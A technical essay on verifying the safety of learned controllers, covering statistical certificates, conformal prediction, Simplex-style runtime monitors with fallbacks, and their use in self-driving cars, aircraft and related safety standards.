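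*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) instead estimates the Lipschitz constant of the motion from many sampled pairs of states, which gives only a lower bound. For the braking car, the estimate would reach the true value of 1 only if two sampled states had exactly the same gap. If either estimate is too low, the margin is too small and the certificate may be false.

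### When only the coefficients are unknown

We can avoid these probabilities if we know more about the form of the equations. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, study discrete-time systems. They assume each variable's next value is a weighted sum of known terms, such as x₁, e^(−x₁) and sin²x₁, with unknown weights. If the list of terms is complete and the data has no noise, a single varied trajectory determines the motion exactly. An SMT solver can then check a neural certificate at every state, as in FOSSIL.

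Their certificates also satisfy a weaker condition than usual. A k-inductive barrier certificate B may rise by up to a fixed amount c at each step, but it must never be higher than it was k steps earlier. Because of these temporary rises, B has to be above (k − 1)c at every unsafe state, instead of just above zero.

Their main example has two state variables and six possible terms. They trained a network with four hidden neurons, using a trajectory of seven points and k = 2. The solver rejected the first candidate and accepted the second. The accepted function fails the ordinary barrier conditions, but another function might satisfy them.

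A trajectory of seven points has six steps, which is just enough to determine six weights for each variable. The weights will fit the data perfectly even if the list is missing a term, so the data can't reveal the omission. For the braking car, suppose the list contains d, v and a constant, but air resistance adds a small v² term. Three steps would still give a perfect fit, and the solver would then check the certificate against a model without air resistance. Wooding and colleagues cite other work that allows for missing terms, but only if engineers can bound their effect.

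### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a bound that holds with a chosen probability, without a Lipschitz constant or any equations. Suppose a rough model predicts where the car will stop, and we record its error in 99 test stops from random starting states. If the next stop comes from the same random process, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when we rank all the errors by size. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 recorded errors. If that recorded error is 1.2 m, we widen the model's predictions by 1.2 m. In general, for m test runs and a failure probability of ε, we use the kth smallest error, where k is (m + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up.

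The 95% is an average over the sets of test stops we could have recorded. With 99 stops, there is a 2.5% chance that the bound covers fewer than 90% of new stops. With 10,000, the share it covers is very unlikely to be more than one percentage point from 95%.

Hashemi and colleagues used conformal prediction to compute reachable sets. They trained a neural network to predict a whole trajectory from its starting state, then used a network verifier to bound the predictions for every allowed starting state. Finally, they widened those bounds to cover the network's prediction error.

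Hashemi and colleagues gave each test run a single score, its largest scaled error over all variables and time steps, so that one bound covers the whole run. An earlier method bounded each variable at each time step separately. For a quadcopter with 12 variables and 100 time steps, that means 1,200 bounds, and a 99.99% guarantee would have required 24 million test runs, compared with the 20,000 that Hashemi and colleagues used.

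The meaning of the guarantee depends on what counts as one sample. In *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate human demonstrations and to supply barrier certificates for the resulting motion. To check a certificate, they drew random states and recorded the worst violation of any condition at each state. This bounds the fraction of states where a condition fails, but as with the scenario approach, a small fraction of bad states could affect many trajectories.

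Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, instead counted each whole simulated run as a sample. They extended Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to black-box systems by trying many commands in the simulator at each state to find the best one. The resulting value function V is only approximate, so they ran the controller from random states and used conformal prediction to choose a safety threshold for V. With a chosen confidence, at most a fraction ε of the states above the threshold lead to a failure. They tested the method on simulated systems, including a car with slipping wheels and a four-legged robot.

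### When the simulator doesn't match reality

These statistical guarantees don't apply if the samples come from a simulator and the new runs come from a real vehicle that behaves differently. Hashemi and colleagues allow for a limited difference between the two. In their experiments, they measured it by the total variation distance τ, the largest difference in any event's probability under the two distributions.

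Suppose we want a 95% guarantee and τ is 0.03. An error bound that fails on 2% of simulated runs fails on at most 5% of real ones, so we need roughly the 98% quantile of the simulated errors instead of the 95% quantile. If τ is 0.05 or more, the bound would have to hold on every possible simulated run. A finite number of runs can't establish that, so the method can't give a 95% guarantee.

The correction made a large difference in their tests:

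| System | Largest τ allowed for | Guarantee | Errors within the bound, corrected | Errors within the bound, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 0.15 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter | 0.25 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Van der Pol oscillator in reverse time | 0.225 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

The quadcopter's reachtubes contained all 10,000 test runs even without the correction, because the network verifier's over-approximation had already made them wide. The oscillator's uncorrected reachtube contained only 56.5% of runs.

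The "real" systems in these tests were also simulations, with more noise added. Hashemi and colleagues used 300,000 trajectories to estimate τ, far more than engineers could usually record from a physical prototype. Engineers with that many real runs could use them to set the error bound directly, without correcting for the simulator.

Total variation also ignores how far the outcomes move. Suppose the simulated car always stops between 0 and 10 cm past its predicted position, while the real car stops between 10 and 20 cm past it. The two ranges meet only at 10 cm, so τ is 1 and the method gives no guarantee, even though an extra 10 cm of margin would cover every real stop. The Wasserstein distance, which Hashemi and colleagues mention as another measure of shift, does account for how far outcomes move.

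Even with a perfect simulator, a probabilistic guarantee for each run may be too weak for a system in wide use. If each emergency stop is safe with probability 99.99%, a fleet that makes 10,000 stops a day could average one failure a day. To show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, engineers would need about 4.6 million random test runs with no failures. This number comes from the formula (1/ε) ln(1/δ) with ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.01, which is correct here because the test doesn't fit anything to the data.

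## Verifying a monitor and a fallback instead of the learned component

A network with billions of parameters is too large for today's programs to verify in a control loop, and random tests can show only that its failures are rare. Engineers can leave the network unverified and add simpler parts that they can verify. A monitor uses a known model to check each action the network proposes. If the action could lead to a state from which a simple fallback controller can't keep the system safe, the monitor switches to the fallback before the system takes that action.

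This design is called the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while a system was running. It is a form of runtime assurance, a term that also covers the quadratic-programme filters described earlier.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose we can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. We run the fast program, let it reorder the list but not change any items, and check that the result is in order, which is quick. If the result is out of order or late, we use the slow program instead. The output is then always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

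Physical systems are harder because we often can't tell whether a command is correct. But we only need to know whether the fallback could still recover if the command were carried out. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle.

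### One decision cycle for the car

Suppose a neural network drives our braking car, and the fallback is full braking at 8 m/s². The brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, and the car keeps its speed during the delay. At 20 m/s it travels 10 m before the brakes act and 25 m while braking, so the monitor must hand over at a gap of at least 37 m instead of 27 m. At a speed of v, the required gap is

v/2 + v²/16 + 2.

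If the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, each cycle goes as follows:

1. The monitor reads the gap and speed, and receives the network's proposed command.
2. It predicts the gap and speed at the next check if the car carries out that command.
3. If the predicted gap is at least the required gap for the predicted speed, it accepts the command.
4. Otherwise, it orders full braking immediately.

When the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 40 m, the monitor accepts a proposal to hold the speed because the gap will be 38 m at the next check. At that check, it rejects the same proposal because the gap would fall to 36 m, and it orders braking instead. The brakes act when the gap is 28 m, and the car stops with 3 m to spare.

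Without the prediction in step 2, the monitor would check only the current gap and would accept the proposal at 37.1 m. By the next check, the gap would be 35.1 m, and the car would stop 10 cm from the obstacle.

Engineers have to prove two things about this design. The first is that the fallback keeps the system safe whatever state the system is in when the monitor switches to it. For the car, the barrier certificate for full braking proves this. The second is that whenever the monitor accepts a command, the fallback will still work at the next check. If the car also starts in a state from which the fallback works, it stays safe in every later cycle. Neither proof depends on the network, so engineers can retrain it without redoing the proofs.

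The second proof has to allow for anything the network might do before the fallback takes effect. If the network could keep accelerating at 6 m/s² during the half-second delay, the car would reach 23 m/s before the brakes acted, and the required gap would be 45.8 m.

Sha also requires that faults in the unverified part of the software not corrupt the verified parts, and that the fallback always run on time. Some systems have a fallback without these proofs. *AutoAgent0* (2026), for example, describes a driving program that brakes when it can't find an acceptable plan, but this braking doesn't have to pass the check that other plans do.

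### Checking driving plans in traffic

In traffic, the monitor also has to predict what other road users might do. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, estimate that there are at least 10⁸² distinct traffic situations, too many to verify in advance, so their program verifies each plan during the drive. It computes every position that each nearby road user could legally reach over the next few seconds and checks that the car's plan avoids them all.

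A plan that covers several seconds often fails the check because it must avoid so many positions. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff) therefore uses only the first part of the intended plan and attaches an emergency manoeuvre to it, such as braking to a stop or swerving into the next lane. The car may start the combined plan only if all of it passes. If the next plan fails, the car continues with the previous one, including its emergency manoeuvre.

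To decide whether the car can stay safe after the plan ends, they use a safe distance to the vehicle ahead:

v²/(2a) − v_f²/(2a_f) + vδ

Here v and a are the car's speed and maximum braking, v_f and a_f are those of the vehicle in front, and δ is the reaction time. This version of the formula assumes the vehicle in front can brake at least as hard as the car. For our car and a stopped obstacle, the formula gives 35 m, or 37 m with the 2 m margin. If the vehicle in front is also moving at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², 12 m is enough, including the margin.

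Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one, they replaced the normal planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side, and the car still stopped in front of a foam dummy vehicle. The scenarios were simple, and in one of them the car that cut in was simulated.

They also recorded four drives by a human in busy traffic near Munich and calculated afterwards when the program would have intervened. In the drive with the most interventions, it failed to verify 101 of 6,157 situations, or 1.64%, which is about 23 seconds of a 23-minute drive. Their percentages imply that 47 of these interventions were justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. The other 54 were false alarms. Most of these occurred because the program didn't account for right-of-way rules, but in 14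 cases its solver failed to find an emergency manoeuvre. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), by Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff, calls the resulting guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. According to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020), the tests were simulations based on recorded Munich traffic.

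More recently, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, put a language model in the planner's place. GPT-4o, which is now an old model, proposed three driving actions in order of preference, such as "decelerate" and "follow lane". The program carried out the first one that passed the check, or the fallback if none did. They compared it with DiLu, a language-model driver without such a check, in three simulated highway settings. Each setting had 30 runs of six seconds:

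| Predicted motion of other cars | Traffic rules in the check | Runs without a collision | Time on the fallback | Distance in the lightest traffic (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu, no check | – | 53–93% | – | 117 |
| Most likely motion | no | 73–83% | 7% | 114 |
| Most likely motion | yes | 97–100% | 25–26% | 84 |
| All possible motions | no | 100% | 4–8% | 114 |
| All possible motions | yes | 100% | 26–27% | 86 |

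When the check covered only the most likely motion, the fallback sometimes started when no safe action was left. Checking against all possible motions prevented every collision and barely reduced the distance travelled in light traffic. Adding the traffic rules made the car use the fallback about a quarter of the time. Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the simulator, which often started the car too close to the vehicle ahead.

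The language model contributed little to safety here. It averaged 5.6 seconds per answer in a separate speed test, while the check took 0.03 seconds. Checking all 12 possible combinations of actions was faster than waiting for the model's answer.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua at Mobileye proposed a similar set of rules in 2017, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS defines safe distances ahead and to the side, and prescribes a response, such as braking, when the car gets too close. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists RSS among the methods for checking driving software at run time.

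The RSS rule for following another vehicle assumes that the car behind accelerates as hard as it can during its response time ρ and only then brakes. If a is its maximum acceleration and b is the braking it can be relied on to deliver, the safe distance is

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f),

where b_f is the hardest braking expected from the vehicle in front. With our car's numbers and a stopped obstacle this is 43.8 m, or 45.8 m with the 2 m margin. That is the gap we calculated for a network that keeps accelerating during the delay.

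The choice of b matters more than the form of the rule. If the car brakes at only 4 m/s², perhaps for comfort, the distance rises to 76.9 m before adding the margin.

Pek and Althoff object that RSS can't give strong guarantees because it assumes that other road users follow common-sense rules. RSS is a rival to their own method, whose guarantee also depends on others obeying rules, though their program drops an assumption about a particular road user once that person breaks it. They also object that RSS lacks a formal specification, but this objection is weaker now because other researchers have written RSS rules in a formal logic.

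### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-known monitor of this kind supervises human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16 fighter jets in 2014. Its fallback is to roll the wings level and pull up. While the pilot flies, the system predicts the path this recovery would follow from the current state, and takes over when waiting longer would bring the aircraft too close to the ground.

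In May 2016, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor radioed the student three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took control and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### Checking a neural certificate during operation

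A neural barrier certificate can be too large to verify over the whole state space. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) checks the certificate only around the states the system meets. The monitor uses the equations of motion and limits on the commands to compute all the states the system could reach within a short time. It acts only if some of these states are unsafe. It then checks the barrier conditions on the parts of the boundary within reach, and triggers the fallback if any condition fails.

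This local check is fast because the conditions reduce to linear inequalities on each linear piece of the certificate, which is a ReLU network. The monitor checks one piece of the boundary and then its neighbours.

Suppose the monitor reads the state every ε seconds, each check takes less than ε, and the fallback needs h seconds. Each check must cover the next 2ε + h seconds, because a result can be up to 2ε old before the next one replaces it. The car in our example needs 3 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, including the delay, so with ε = 0.1 each check must cover the next 3.2 seconds.

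They tested the method on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a new command every 0.1 seconds. For a certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons, a program that checks the whole state space hadn't finished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when looking 20 seconds ahead. It found violations of this certificate in five of 323 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 at 20 seconds.

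A proof completed before launch would establish that the satellite stays safe for all time from every allowed starting state, whereas the monitor establishes only that the certificate holds for the next few seconds of the current run. The monitor may raise an alarm at any moment, and safety then depends on the fallback. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the fallback may not act in time if the system is close to leaving the certified region.

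A certificate can still be useful where it holds, even if it is wrong elsewhere. Engineers can also use counterexamples from the monitor for retraining.

### What can still go wrong

The monitor relies on perception. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view. If our car's detector misses the obstacle, the monitor will accept every command until the crash. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the design to perception, where a learned system and a simpler safety component cooperate. The two are less likely to fail in the same way if they use different algorithms or sensors.

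Designers can handle hidden obstacles by assuming that one might be there. If a bend limits our car's view to 20 m, and a stationary car might be just out of sight, our car must go no faster than 13.4 m/s. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies this approach to hidden road users, keeping a safe alternative ready for all their possible movements. Its guarantee assumes that the car starts in a safe state and that the computed reachable sets include every reachable state. In practice, it uses traffic rules to limit these sets, so they may not cover a hidden driver who breaks the rules.

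Some systems have no safe stop. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a walking robot that freezes mid-step may fall over. Hobbs and colleagues argue that, as in the backup set method, the fallback only has to reach states in which the system can remain. An aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit around its target that needs no thrust. A small disturbance could push the system out of these states, so they recommend a controller that brings it back. A walking robot's fallback might have to take several more steps before the robot can stand still, which requires a much more complicated model than the car's.

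Even for a car, stopping isn't always safe, because emergency braking can be hazardous in dense traffic (*PC-Diffuser*, 2026). *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several fallbacks at once and uses one that works in the current situation. It reports fewer failures than with a single fallback. It also reports tests on a real rover among pedestrians and a quadrotor among virtual obstacles. Its safety guarantee still needs certified fallbacks.

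A cautious monitor may also intervene too often. A gentler fallback makes this worse because it has to start earlier. If our car's fallback brakes at 4 m/s², the required gap at 20 m/s rises from 37 to 62 m. A gentler stop also takes longer, so the monitor has to account for more positions that other road users might reach. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort and caution. To limit unnecessary interventions, Pek and Althoff start the emergency manoeuvre as late as possible and cancel it once a new plan passes the check.

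Finally, engineers can replace the learned component without repeating the safety argument only under certain conditions. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) says that nobody had stated these conditions precisely, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates them. For example, suppose the safety argument relies on a statistical bound on the detector's errors, measured while an old network was driving. A new network might take the car into situations where the detector is worse, and the bound would no longer apply.

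### What standards and regulators ask for

Safety standards generally require an argument supported by evidence, but not a particular kind of proof. Hobbs and colleagues write that designers in commercial aviation must deal with any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone would need about 4.6 billion hours without a failure to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below this threshold.

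Aviation already accepts designs in which a highly assured component limits a less assured one. Sha describes an autopilot certified to Level A, the strictest software level, that takes commands from a guidance system certified only to Level C. ASTM F3269 is a standard practice for using runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of complex aircraft functions. But a learned component still needs scrutiny even when it has a monitor. *GURU* (2026) reports that guidance from European and US aviation regulators and a process standard still in development place learned components within a development process that includes independent verification.

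For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue that a planner wouldn't need certification under this standard if a verified monitor checks every plan. But ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in glare. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses AI components, including their training data. UL 4600 calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe, and lets the developer choose the methods. A proof about the monitor could support part of such a case, but the developer would still need evidence about perception and other road users.

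Some rules contain a safe-distance calculation of their own. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a car to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in if, among other conditions, the time to collision is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in m/s. Multiplying this time by v gives the matching gap, v²/12 + 0.35v. That is how much the gap shrinks if the car waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² until the speeds are equal. At a difference of 20 m/s, it is about 40 m. Standards for industrial robots take a similar approach when people work nearby. One permitted method is to keep a minimum distance that allows for the person's movement, the robot's reaction and stopping time, and errors in the sensors.
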